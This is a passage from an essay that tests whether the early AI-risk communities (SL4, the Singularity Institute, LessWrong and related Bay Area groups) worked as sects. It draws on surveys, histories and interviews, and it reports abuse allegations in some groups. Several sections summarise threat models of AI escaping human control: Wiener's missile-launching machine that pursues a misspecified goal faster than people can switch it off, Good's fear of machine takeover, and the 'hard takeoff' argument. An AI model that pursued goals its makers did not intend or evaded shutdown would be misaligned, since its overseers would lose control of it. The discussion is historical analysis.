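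The main difficulty for this defense is the Singularitarian list, the most sect-like of the three. The Singularitarians wanted the singularity "as fast as possible", and their charter banned any discussion of whether a future was desirable in principle, along with philosophy, ethics and morality in general. For a time, this boundary kept out the question of whether a superintelligence would be good for people, and anyone who wanted to ask it had to go back to the Extropians.

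Yudkowsky also feared extinction before there is any evidence that organization could have shaped that fear. By 1999, when he was barely out of his teens, he already believed that nanotechnology might sterilize the Earth, a fear that any reader of Drexler could have picked up. After 2000, he came to see AI as a threat to humanity rather than its rescuer.

The danger the Institute described in 2004 only partly fits what cultural theory expects of a sect. It was vast and irreversible, but a sect is also expected to blame corrupt outsiders, and the Institute's policy restricted the Institute itself. Its members thought they might destroy the world by building the wrong thing, and they proposed a mathematical theory as the remedy. A group that needed an enemy to hold it together could more easily have found one among the regulators and "entropians" of the earlier documents.

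The alarm was also largely one person's at first. Others who read the same list under the same rules came to different conclusions. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard shared the worry about unsafe AI and had written a book with his own solution to it. He posted his *SIAI critique*, an attack on the Institute's safety guidelines, to SL4. The Institute answered him, and a lively discussion followed. Goertzel suggested that much of the disagreement was about how quickly the singularity would develop. Under the stricter accounts of sects, Hibbard should have been denounced or expelled rather than answered.

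The Singularitarians had the strongest boundary and so matter most for testing the theory, but they left the fewest records because they asked members not to quote one another. The Extropians published everything. The archives also don't show whom Yudkowsky turned away, how many people read without posting, or what members told each other by private email and at conferences. Some members may have been close enough in daily life to raise their group score considerably. The surviving records suggest a loose network of individualists with a smaller, more selective circle inside it, whose members grew more afraid of AI as they worked on it.

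## The rationalist circles around LessWrong

The rationalists shared far more with one another than most members of the mailing lists did. Many had read the same long series of essays. Some moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and lived together, and a few worked for organizations that other members had started. If any of the early communities formed a sect, it was probably this one.

The essays, known as the Sequences, were the Overcoming Bias posts that Yudkowsky had used to start LessWrong. A history of LessWrong on the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), describes them as collections arranged by theme, with a set reading order. They gave readers a shared vocabulary and shared opinions to argue about. But people used the site in very different ways, so a description that fits a programmer who glanced at it over lunch won't fit someone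 who shared a house with other members.

### Readers and residents

Scott Alexander, who became one of LessWrong's best-known writers, surveyed its readers in 2009 and then every year from 2011 to 2014. In *2011 Survey Results* he reported 1,090 responses. Half of the people who gave a figure spent 15 minutes a day or less on the site. About 8 percent had never looked at the Sequences, while 23 percent had read almost all of them. Only 231 people had been to a meetup. In the 2012 survey, nearly half of respondents had never posted or commented.

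The committed members were a small minority. In 2013, 94 of 1,636 respondents said they interacted with the community in person all the time, and 112 of 1,503 said so in 2014. These figures are probably too low, because Alexander knew people who had built their lives around the community and never took the survey.

The fullest account of life among them is *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, a 2025 investigation for the magazine Asterisk by Brennan, who is a rationalist. Brennan interviewed ten people who had belonged to or been close to various groups in the community. Brennan calls the community closely knit, and the interviewees included exes, former clients and the father of a friend of Brennan's child.

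Benton House was the first rationalist group house, and its founders wanted to recruit talented young rationalists. Residents learned to drive, looked for programming jobs and played games that tested how well they judged their own certainty. Mike Blume, who had arrived depressed and unemployed, told Brennan that he used to get himself up in the morning by remembering that the "lightcone" "depends on me getting out of bed". The lightcone is rationalist jargon for the entire future of the observable universe. Olson's free-rider problem disappears for someone who thinks like this. Blume needed no orders, because the stakes were so large that even his own small effort seemed worth making.

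The table applies the seven questions to the readers, the Bay Area circle, and Leverage Research, a private research organization. Leverage is the best documented of the community's high-demand groups, which ask for a great deal of their members' time and loyalty.

| | Readers of the website | Bay Area circle | Leverage Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may join?** | Anyone | Mostly friends of members, and people whom the houses and institutes choose | People it takes on as researchers |
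| **How much time does it take?** | About 10 to 15 minutes a day | Much of their free time, for some | Nearly all of it |
| **How far does it reach into work and home?** | Hardly at all | Some members share houses, employers and partners | Work, housing, meals, therapy and romance |
| **Who holds rank?** | Yudkowsky, the moderators and popular writers | Managers of the institutes, and people with a reputation | The organization's managers, and trainers who also undergo training |
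| **What rules bind members?** | Norms of argument | Few formal ones | Secrecy, even between its own research groups |
| **How does the group punish offenders?** | Downvotes, deletion and bans | Mostly by avoiding them | Seldom by dismissal |
| **What does leaving cost?** | Almost nothing | Friends, and perhaps a home or a job | Nearly everything at once |

The readers score low on both axes, as the Extropians did. LessWrong does rank people publicly by karma, a running total of other readers' votes on what they write. But anyone can earn karma by writing things others like, so it resembles success in a market more than an officer's rank. Karma is also distributed very unequally. In 2012 the average respondent had 1,078 points and the median had 4.5.

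The Bay Area circle is harder to place. It bound its members more closely than a professional society does, but many of them could earn a living without it. In 2011, 38 percent of all survey respondents worked for for-profit companies and 3 percent for nonprofits, while most of the rest were students. Blume now works as a programmer and donates to nonprofits in AI safety and global health, a career path Brennan calls common among rationalists. According to Asterisk's *rat traps*, rationalist writing came from the periphery of the internet but has had an outsized influence in Silicon Valley. A group whose members work in the technology industry is not much like the Amish, or like a border group that has withdrawn from the center.

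LessWrong's founder, Yudkowsky, doesn't fit the picture of an anxious sect leader either. He had great prestige, but Brennan describes him as distant from every attempt to build the community, from Benton House onward, and as surrounding himself with people who disagree with him. According to the EA Forum's history, around 2013 he turned mainly to writing fan fiction, and Alexander started his own blog.

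At least once, he used an authority over the site that no trader has over a market. In 2010 he deleted a post because he thought reading it might harm people, and he stopped members from discussing it. Some complained that the ban kept them from explaining why the post was wrong.

### A culture of objections

In the 2012 survey, Alexander asked people to describe LessWrong in 140 characters or less. One wrote "EY cult", after Yudkowsky's initials. Three years earlier, Yudkowsky had complained of nearly the opposite.

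In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* (2009), he recalled a fundraising appeal he had sent to several mailing lists for a nonprofit, which the later book version identifies as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Almost at once, people began posting reasons for not giving. Some questioned the institute's philosophy, and others suggested richer donors but didn't offer to approach them. Other people were donating, one of them $111.11 with an enthusiastic note, but none of them told the lists, so as far as each could see, nobody else had given anything.

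He compared this with the synagogue of his childhood, where members called out their pledges from their seats and those with objections kept them for another time. Someone he knew had wondered why a flying-saucer religion could attract tens of thousands of people when a rationalist cause couldn't find one thousand. He answered that atheists, libertarians, programmers and science-fiction fans had learned to admire defiance but not how to agree in public. "Our exclusively individualist traditions", he wrote, "sabotage our ability to cooperate."

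This is strong evidence against premise 4, and Yudkowsky had no wish to provide it. Belief in a vast danger is supposed to help a sect overcome free riding. The Singularity Institute was devoted to such a danger, yet Yudkowsky still had trouble getting people to admit that they had paid. The surveys also count against the premise. In both 2012 and 2014, at least three quarters of the people who answered the question had given nothing that year to the institute or to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking. But many respondents were students or casual readers, so the figure is weak evidence about the residents.

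Yudkowsky thought his group was not enough like a sect, and he hoped to move it somewhat in that direction without giving up dissent. He imagined training rationalists to be comfortable with agreement, perhaps by having them all come in uniform one day, and he insisted that some things are worth dying for.

Members also criticized the institute on its founder's website. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a long and unfavorable review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, appeared on LessWrong after people had repeatedly asked GiveWell for its opinion. Yudkowsky and the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, posted replies, and GiveWell's reviewer counted Muehlhauser's open recognition of the problems in the institute's favor. People who left LessWrong could also explain their reasons there. In the discussion of one farewell post, *leaving lesswrong for a more rational life*,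 a reader complained that the Sequences had become a static document that nobody updated in response to criticism. Cultural Theory predicts that a sect would treat such critics and former members as traitors.

Yudkowsky thought people invented clever objections partly to signal that they belonged to the nonconformist community. Members also shared some unusual opinions. In the 2014 data, Alexander noticed that the same people tended to accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, freezing the dead for later revival, and the mission of Yudkowsky's institute, a pattern he called an "Agrees with the Sequences Factor". This orthodoxy was loose, since the correlation between belief in many worlds and support for the institute's mission was 0.26, so each accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in the other.

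### The members' own theory of cults

The rationalists worried about becoming a cult long before journalists wrote about the possibility. A page on LessWrong collects members' posts on the subject, dated from 2007 to 2023.

In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that any group with an unusual goal drifts toward worshiping its leaders and despising outsiders, whether the goal is good, bad or silly. He compared such a group to a house in summer, which stays cool only while the air conditioner runs. Calling the cause "rationality" would no more prevent the drift than a sign saying "Cold!" would cool the house. His main example was an allegation that senior Wikipedia administrators had become obsessed with banning critics. He thought it pointless to ask whether a group is a cult, and better to ask how cultish it is and where.

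Douglas would have agreed that it is a matter of degree, but she would have disputed the rest. Yudkowsky's explanation relies on human nature, which is the same everywhere. In Douglas's, the kind of trouble a group gets into depends on how it is organized, so a ministry and a commune go wrong in different ways. Yudkowsky's theory predicts only that a drifting group will believe more strongly in whatever it already believed, not that it will come to fear for the planet.

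*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, from the same month, describes one way this could happen. Yudkowsky took the idea from physics, where a cloud of atoms cools because the fastest ones escape. Suppose ten members rate their confidence in the group's doctrine on a scale from 1 to 10, and each gives a different number. The average is 5.5. After some embarrassment, the three least confident members leave, and the average rises to 7 although nobody has changed their mind. The remaining members then hear mostly from the convinced, and some may become more confident.

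He thought this had happened to the followers of Ayn Rand, the novelist and philosopher of selfishness, when a scandal over her love affair drove many of them away. He had also seen it on a transhumanist mailing list, where a few social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of them quit, which shifted the list's politics to the left. An observer who arrived afterward might have thought that something about the list's organization made its members left-wing.

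Douglas and Wildavsky argue that sect leaders stress a danger to stop people from leaving. In Yudkowsky's account, the belief hardens because people have already left, even if no leader does anything. We would expect fervor in a small group after a split under either explanation, so finding it would not show which is right. Both explanations rest on little more than anecdotes.

He advised waiting to expel somebody until well after it seems justified, because once the oddest member has gone, someone else becomes the oddest. He made an exception for technical mailing lists, which he thought had to exclude even kindly people who didn't know the subject. SL4 had followed a similar policy. He added that his theory of moderation might not have served him very well in practice.

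### Which catastrophe they expected

If fear of AI held the rationalists together, one would expect them to name AI as the most likely catastrophe. In 2012 Alexander asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100, and the lists of dangers in the other years were nearly the same. The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each one.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
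|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineered pandemic** | 17.8 | 23.0 | 22.8 | 20.6 |
| **Unfriendly AI** | 16.5 | 13.5 | 14.2 | 16.2 |
| **Environmental collapse** | 13.3 | 14.5 | 15.3 | 14.5 |
| **Nuclear war** | 13.9 | 13.1 | 12.8 | 15.8 |
| **Economic or political collapse** | 12.3 | 11.6 | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| **Natural pandemic** | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| **Asteroid** | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| **Nanotechnology** | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

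(The 2011 figure for environmental collapse follows from its 145 votes, which don't match the percentage that Alexander printed.)

Engineered pandemics ranked above AI in all four years. Environmental collapse, the danger that most concerned the border in the 1970s, also ranked above AI in 2012 and 2013, although Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, had spent a decade warning about AI. Nanotechnology, which had terrified Yudkowsky in 1999 and headed Bostrom's list in 2002, always ranked last or second to last.

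One reader remarked that the 2011 results looked bad for the Singularity Institute, since 38.5 percent of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences. Another replied that if everyone had named AI, critics would have called it groupthink. The second reader had a point. A theory of sects should be open to contrary evidence, and the votes provide some, because no single danger ever received a quarter of them and members of a sect should agree more than that about what threatens them.

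The survey is less damaging to premise 4 than it looks, for two reasons. First, the wording of the question allowed respondents to worry about AI without naming it. They might have thought that a pandemic was more likely to kill 90% of people but AI was more likely to kill everyone, or they might have expected dangerous AI only after 2100. When Alexander asked for the date of the singularity in 2011, the median answer was 2080, and at least a quarter of the answers fell after 2100. Second, many respondents who didn't name AI still supported work on it. In 2014 they rated the institute's mission 3.9 out of 5 on average, but its effectiveness only 3.2.

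The other reason is that casual readers dominate the figures. One member reanalyzed the 2011 answers of 822 people, combining karma, reading of the Sequences and time in the community into a single measure of how strongly each person belonged. Those with stronger ties named AI as the most likely catastrophe more often, expected the singularity sooner and thought humanity less likely to reach 2100 without a disaster. The analysis doesn't report how much more often they named AI, and it can't show whether belonging taught people to fear AI or whether people who didn't fear it lost interest and left. The second explanation would be an example of evaporative cooling, which Yudkowsky had described on the same site.

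Knowledge of computers doesn't seem to explain who feared AI. In another member's breakdown, apparently of the 2012 answers, 14.4 percent of the people who worked with computers named AI, hardly more than respondents overall, and 23.7 percent of them named engineered pandemics. AI specialists made up 3.9 percent of respondents in 2011 and 2.8 percent in 2014.

The members' politics would have puzzled Wildavsky. In 2011, 34.5 percent called themselves liberal, 32.3 percent libertarian, 26.6 percent socialist and 2.8 percent conservative. By 2014 libertarians had fallen to 25.2 percent, while liberals and social democrats (Alexander had changed the label from "socialist") together made up two thirds. If libertarians stand in for individualists, socialists for egalitarians and conservatives for defenders of hierarchy, LessWrong drew its readers from both of the low-grid corners of Douglas's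 diagram and hardly any from the hierarchy corner. Her theory predicts that individualists and egalitarians will disagree most about technology. Members with strong ties to the community were more often libertarian, but only because those who had been there since Overcoming Bias were. If Rayner was right, people's politics are a poor guide to how their group is organized in any case.

### The high-demand groups

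Brennan counts "perhaps half a dozen" small groups with very strange beliefs in the community's history and describes three at length. Brennan prefers to call the worst of them "dysfunctional" to avoid arguing about what counts as a cult.

Leverage Research consisted of many small teams, some of which developed a general theory of how people's beliefs and goals fit together. Members applied it to one another in sessions that lasted for hours. Some came to believe that mental processes could pass from one person to another, and called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Brennan reports that the organization finally broke into factions that fought each other with occult rituals. Black Lotus was a Burning Man camp whose leader taught that people are selfish and deceive themselves about it. Brennan reports allegations of sexual abuse and of pressure to take drugs there.

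The third group is a loose set of vegan anarchist transhumanists whom outsiders call the Zizians, and Brennan links them to six violent deaths. By August 2025 police had arrested a man for allegedly murdering the main witness in a criminal case against several members, though the courts may have ruled since then. Brennan blames the violence on an obscure version of decision theory, the formal study of how to choose, which held that one should always escalate when threatened. But no former members were available to interview, and Brennan calls anything written about the group's inner life speculative.

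These groups were much closer to sects than the wider community was. Leverage staff lived together, dated one another and even had the organization handle their mail, and some felt helpless after leaving. Leverage disliked firing people and moved them between teams, so it kept both members its methods were harming and members who were harming others. The secretive teams became paranoid about sabotage. Douglas's description of sects includes both weak punishment and suspicion of traitors. Brennan's sources were clear that Leverage had no single villain and that everyone in the worst teams was both a victim and a perpetrator, which fits Douglas's idea of a loop that nobody designed.

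Brennan traces what went wrong to the promise, suggested in the Sequences, that people could learn to think so well that they would solve their own problems and help save the world. This promise appealed especially to people with serious problems, who were less able to leave a bad group. The rationalists also admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on every implication of a belief, and they distrust conventional experts. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the groups, said that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

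AI mattered here mainly because it gave people a reason to put up with unpleasant experiences. Many rationalists believed that AI would soon cause human extinction unless somebody made a heroic effort, but few had the skills to help. Some attached themselves to any project that was presented as important. If depression or procrastination was keeping someone from saving the world, ten hours of painful talk about it might seem worthwhile. This is the best evidence in the record that a vast danger can keep people in a group they would otherwise leave.

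Most of the people Brennan interviewed said the beliefs themselves did the damage and that isolation and pressure only made it worse, whereas Douglas put organization first. Members may not be the best judges of this, since a functional explanation assumes that they don't see how their beliefs serve the group. Brennan's comparisons slightly favor Douglas. Leverage teams with an outside goal, such as the one that developed a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal, while the teams that spent their days examining one another did not. Benton House had idealistic and vulnerable residents too, but they were learning to program. CFAR taught techniques for changing one's mind, but it mostly tested them on outside volunteers for about an hour each. However, the groups that turned inward may have attracted different people from the start.

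Nobody knows whether the rationalists produce more such groups than other subcultures do. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that they were no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Ten interviews are too few to settle the question, and half a dozen groups is a small number compared with the thousand or more people who answered Alexander's survey each year.

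The groups that turned out to be sects fit premise 4 poorly. Leverage and Black Lotus were closed to outsiders and believed in hidden enemies, but in Brennan's account their members spent their days on psychology, demons and each other's motives. The steady public argument about AI took place at LessWrong, where anyone could join in, and at an institute that had trouble raising money from people who agreed with it.

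## Did the groups' organization cause the concern?

The public argument about AI went on mostly outside the groups that were most like sects. This makes premise 5, that the early carriers chose AI risk because they were organized as sects, hard to believe as it stands. Organization may still have had some part in it, though. If the sectarian explanation is right, we should find that:

1. The bounded group came first and the alarm followed.
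2. The alarm grew as the boundary hardened.
3. People who left the group lost their alarm.
4. Groups with similar organization chose similar dangers.
5. Looser groups with the same information did not become alarmed.

The order of events partly fits the idea that the groups' organization caused the concern. Yudkowsky's closed list and SL4 both came before the Singularity Institute's 2004 policy against starting dangerous projects. Bostrom's case looks similar. *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a profile of him, says that he emailed and met fellow transhumanists as a student, co-founded their association in 1998, and was studying existential risks by 2001. But most people join a group that shares their interests before they publish anything on its subject, so this order is common whether or not the group causes their opinions.

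The link between a group's boundary and its alarm about AI is weaker. The Singularitarians had the firmest boundary of the mailing lists, and they were the most impatient for superintelligence. LessWrong was open to all. The one finding in the theory's favor is that LessWrong readers with stronger ties to the community more often named AI as the most likely catastrophe.

There is very little evidence about people who left, because Alexander's surveys reached people who still read the site. Ben Goertzel gave up his title as the Institute's Director of Research, but he had never shared the alarm, so his case doesn't show whether leaving reduces it. A survey of former members could settle the question. If most of them still feared AI ten years after leaving, it would be hard to argue that the group had sustained their fear.

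### Wiener, Good and Joy

Norbert Wiener, a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lectured in Chicago in December 1959 to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. *Science* printed a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, Wiener discussed a checkers program that used the record of its past games to adjust the weight it gave each feature of the board. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape their makers' effective control.

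He then imagined a machine that learned from war games when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. Since machines act faster than people can follow, people might not realize in time that they should switch it off. He concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

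The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War, expected machines to design better machines until an "explosion" occurred, which might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race (*Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, 1959). Good (1962) wanted there to eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. He still favored building it. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that human survival depended on building one early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the 1966 paper usually leave out its condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

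Good had hoped that a superintelligent machine would save humanity, but by 1998 he had come to fear that it would do the opposite. In a short autobiography for an award, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". As New Statesman (2023) also reports, he thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent a takeover by machines, and that people were lemmings. Nobody read the text aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks that probably only Good's assistant knew it existed. Barrat describes Good's regular Saturday dinner with a fellow statistician in Virginia but mentions no movement. Yudkowsky reversed himself in the same way after 2000, but he did so among followers, whereas Good was more or less alone.

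Bill Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his worry to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a technology conference. Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or fuse with them, and gave him part of a forthcoming book that presented this as a utopia. Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the danger. He grouped robots with engineered organisms and nanotechnology because all three can copy themselves, so a single one released by accident might become many.

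A defender of cultural theory can fairly reply that the theory is about groups. Individuals have always had alarming thoughts, but nothing like SL4 formed around any of these three men. Sectarian organization might explain why some people kept discussing a danger that others had only noticed. This claim is narrower than premise 5 but more plausible.

### Optimists who knew the argument

Joy's essay also describes something close to an experiment, in which he gave friends Kurzweil's book and watched them read a passage predicting that people would drift into dependence on machines. Readers learned on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Joy then flew to Los Angeles to discuss it with the computer designer Danny Hillis, who told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to outcompete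 humans as North American mammals had displaced South American marsupials, and Joy was more troubled by this than Moravec seems to have been.

These men belonged to the same loose network of engineers, writers and conference speakers. They had much the same information but reacted very differently, so differences in organization can't explain why some were more alarmed than others.

Goertzel is an especially useful case because he knew the Institute from the inside. In 2008 it had helped to fund OpenCog, his project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities like a person's. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), a post on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben, he named the belief he rejected: that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He had found no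 clear statement of the argument for it, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, so he put one together himself:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon drift into something that cares little for people.
- Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that people can't stop it (a "hard takeoff").
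- If the machine's designers haven't proved it friendly, a hard takeoff will probably produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. Human values had already changed a great deal and seemed robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a machine had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He wanted to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, and study their ethics by experiment.

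Goertzel agreed that AGI could, at worst, wipe out humanity, but he worried more about malicious people using early AGIs. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) disagreed about probabilities, but they began with what they agreed on, including that technology could prevent involuntary death and that humanity was on a risky course in general.

He also named Robin Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil as people who knew the Institute's view well and didn't accept it. Bostrom's place on that list is doubtful, since he ranked badly programmed superintelligence high among the dangers he listed. But Hanson had written for the same blog as Yudkowsky, and Kurzweil was an adviser to the Institute.

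The table sets these cases beside groups from earlier sections.

| Case | Organization | Knew the idea of runaway AI? | Worried about AI risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | University | Yes, he worked out much of it | Yes |
| Good, 1959–1998 | Universities | Yes, he worked out much of it | A little at first, strongly by 1998 |
| Joy, 2000 | Company and professional friends | Yes | Yes, along with other technologies |
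| Kurzweil, late 1990s | Loose network of technologists | Yes | Not much; he foresaw a utopia |
| Goertzel, 2010 | Companies, and ties to the Institute | Yes | He thought catastrophe possible but unlikely |
| Singularitarians list, 1999 | Strong boundary, little formal rank | Yes | No, they wanted AI sooner |
| Singularity Institute, 2004 | Tiny staff around a founder | Yes | Yes |
| LessWrong's committed members, 2011 | Fairly strong ties | Yes | More often than casual readers |
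| Leverage Research | Close to a sect | Yes | Not its main work, which was psychology |
| Clamshell Alliance | Egalitarian protest group | Probably not | No, it feared a nuclear plant |
| Amish | Egalitarian religious communities | Presumably not | No |

Sectarian organization was neither necessary nor sufficient for concern about AI, because some people worried without belonging to a sect and some sect-like groups knew the idea but focused on other things. The Amish and the Clamshell Alliance are weaker evidence than the other cases, since they hadn't heard of the danger. The cases also aren't a random sample. Wiener, Good and Joy are in the table because people remember them. Organization could still have made concern somewhat more likely, much as smoking makes lung cancer more likely although some smokers never get it.

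### The argument, the career, the belief and the money

Perhaps the argument came first and attracted readers on its own. Wiener and Good had published much of it by the mid-1960s. Timelines lists "Coding a Transhuman AI" first among the documents Yudkowsky wrote between 1998 and 2002, and the Sequences later brought in readers who had met none of the members. The argument could also persuade people who rejected the group, and who therefore didn't hold the belief for the group's sake. On its blog, GiveWell (2010) accepted that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off, but it didn't think the Institute was a good place to send money.

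This account has two problems. Yudkowsky's early documents, around which the first members gathered, urged people to build AI quickly, and the argument had been in print for more than thirty years without attracting a group. In a passage reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. And if Goertzel couldn't find the reasoning set out in one place in 2010, members must have learned it from scattered posts and from each other. A written argument explains why members worried about AI rather than something else, but it needed people willing to keep discussing it.

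Hobbyists may also have been freer to discuss AI risk because the subject would have embarrassed a professional, but that freedom doesn't explain why they were concerned about it. A graduate student who told her supervisor in 1999 that machines might exterminate humanity could have damaged her prospects, whereas Yudkowsky had no academic career to damage. Wiener, Good and Joy fit this explanation well, because a famous professor or a rich executive can also sound odd without much risk. But thousands of other tenured professors were just as safe and kept quiet.

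Cultural theory and career incentives can both explain why AI departments were silent. The career explanation implies that many AI researchers were privately worried, whereas the cultural one implies that they were sincerely calm. The limited evidence favors calm. Dechter (2013), in *Is AI scary?*, wrote that he had spent months trying to create an AI algorithm and was "not remotely worried". Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, observed that the people who saw no problem with AI tended to work in AI. They may have been complacent, or they may simply have known how badly their programs worked.

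Technophiles may also have been quicker to worry about AI because they already believed that machines could become superintelligent. People don't fear a machine they consider impossible, and most people in the 1990s had probably never thought about one. The transhumanists had discussed superintelligence for years, and the people at the 2007 Singularity Summit, whom Reason (2007) called "technosavants", focused on little else that weekend. This belief was surely part of the cause, but it also made Kurzweil hopeful and Goertzel impatient to start building. It existed at the center of the profession too. Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT, a leading AI researcher, as expecting a machine of average human intelligence within eight years, which would then teach itself to genius level in a few months, yet his laboratory did not become a center of concern about AI risk.

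The remaining factor is money. According to interview notes on Open Philanthropy's website (2011), the Singularity Institute was spending about $500,000 a year in February 2011. It had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, and $250,000 of that, or between 36 and 50 percent, came from Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal. *SIAI*, a review of the Institute's tax filings by a reader who came to favor donating, found that Thiel and a few other large donors had provided most of its revenue.

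The pattern continued after the Institute became MIRI. MIRI's *Top Contributors* gives a total of 4,813 contributors, but the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had given $15.9 million, nearly three times as much as the next largest donor, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. Open Philanthropy intended its 2017 grant to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. Dustin Moskovitz gave another $10 million after MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*. Most of the largest individual donors in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* made their money in software or cryptocurrency, which puts them in the market in Douglas's scheme.

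A group's leaders have less need to frighten members into staying when a rich patron supports the group, as public money supported the Israeli religious communities. Without Thiel and a few others, the Institute might well have closed, and fewer people would have worked on AI risk full time. But a mailing list costs almost nothing to run, and donors have to be persuaded that a cause matters before they support it. The Institute had been warning about AI for at least two years before Thiel's first known gift in 2006.

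The written argument best explains why the concern was about AI, and the technophiles' belief explains why they took it seriously when others didn't. Money and freedom from career pressure help explain how a few of them could keep at it. Organization therefore played a small part at most. Friendships and a shared purpose may have kept people discussing the subject when outsiders found it ridiculous, but friends in a chess club or a university department could have done the same for each other.

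### One binder, two groups

Historical records can't fully separate these causes because people chose their own groups. In a hypothetical experiment set in 2000, a researcher randomly divides sixty volunteers into two groups of thirty. Everyone gets the same binder, containing Wiener's lecture, Good's papers, Joy's essay and the best objections to them. One group forms a committee with a chair, salaries, ranks and fixed duties. The other shares a large house, with no pay and nobody in charge. At the beginning and end of the year, each volunteer ranks eleven dangers on a secret ballot, and each group publishes a joint statement.

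Douglas would expect the people in the house to rank AI higher on their ballots and blame the companies building it, and the committee to draft a procedure and stop there. If only the binder changes people's minds, the two groups' ballots should look alike. If fear for one's career matters, the committee's ballots should look like the house's, but its public statement should be milder. If earlier enthusiasm for technology matters most, opinions should vary more within each group than between the groups, since drawing lots would have spread the enthusiasts across both. Money from a rich admirer would affect only which group was still meeting the following year.

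The house would probably become more extreme than the committee, because people who hear mostly from each other tend to move further in the direction they already lean. But that direction could be optimistic, and a house of people as hopeful as Goertzel might end the year more hopeful than it began. The result would support Douglas only if the house became pessimistic even when most of its members started out optimistic. The closest historical parallel is the Singularitarians list, which started out optimistic, and its surviving records show no turn to pessimism.

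### If the belief helped the group, is it false?

Some people would go further and use the sectarian explanation to dismiss the danger. Their argument has four steps:

1. Fear of AI helped the group hold together.
2. Members held the fear because it helped the group.
3. What holds a group together has nothing to do with what machines will do.
4. So the fear is unreliable, and outsiders may ignore it.

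There is some evidence that the fear helped. It got Mike Blume out of bed and persuaded some people to put up with hours of painful talk, though it did little to get donors to speak up for Yudkowsky's institute. But the cases above give little sign of the chain of causes that Elster asked for, which is needed to show that members held the fear *because* it helped.

The third step is mostly right. A false danger might unite people as well as a real one, at least until they saw evidence that it was false. But people can have two reasons for a belief. A member might believe in the danger partly because they enjoy the group's company and partly because they have checked the argument.

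Even if the first three steps were true, the conclusion would not follow. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. The danger from AI may be real whatever led people to worry about it, as with the protesters' reactor.

The origin of a belief matters to someone whose only evidence is that other people hold it. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a danger is real, and then a group raises the alarm. How much the outsider should raise that estimate depends heavily on what sort of group it is.

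| | A group that nearly always finds a danger | A group that seldom raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if the danger is real | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of an alarm if it is not | 80% | 10% |
| Outsider's estimate after the alarm | 5.6% | 24% |

An alarm from the excitable group hardly changes the estimate and doesn't push it below 5 percent. Showing that a group would have worried whether or not the danger was real removes a reason to believe in it, but isn't evidence against it.

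The rationalists gave outsiders some reason to apply such a discount. The committed members lived and worked together, and some of them thought outsiders reasoned badly, which makes outside criticism easy to ignore. When Goertzel wrote about his own project in 2010, many commenters influenced by the Institute told him they hoped it would fail before it killed everyone. One said that going ahead without complete certainty was "committing the Holocaust", a tone that fits Douglas's account of such groups. The Institute's leaders, however, kept Goertzel on as an adviser and invited speakers who disagreed with them to their conferences.

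Rationalists can answer that they admire people who change their minds, so their community should correct its mistakes faster than most. It may, but its members are poorly placed to judge whether they live up to that ideal. A sensible outsider would also give little weight to the number of people who worry, since a hundred people who learned to fear AI from the same essays provide closer to one independent opinion than a hundred. Wiener and Good are stronger evidence, because neither belonged to the group and both wrote before Yudkowsky was born. Joy is weaker evidence, since he got the idea from a transhumanist's book.

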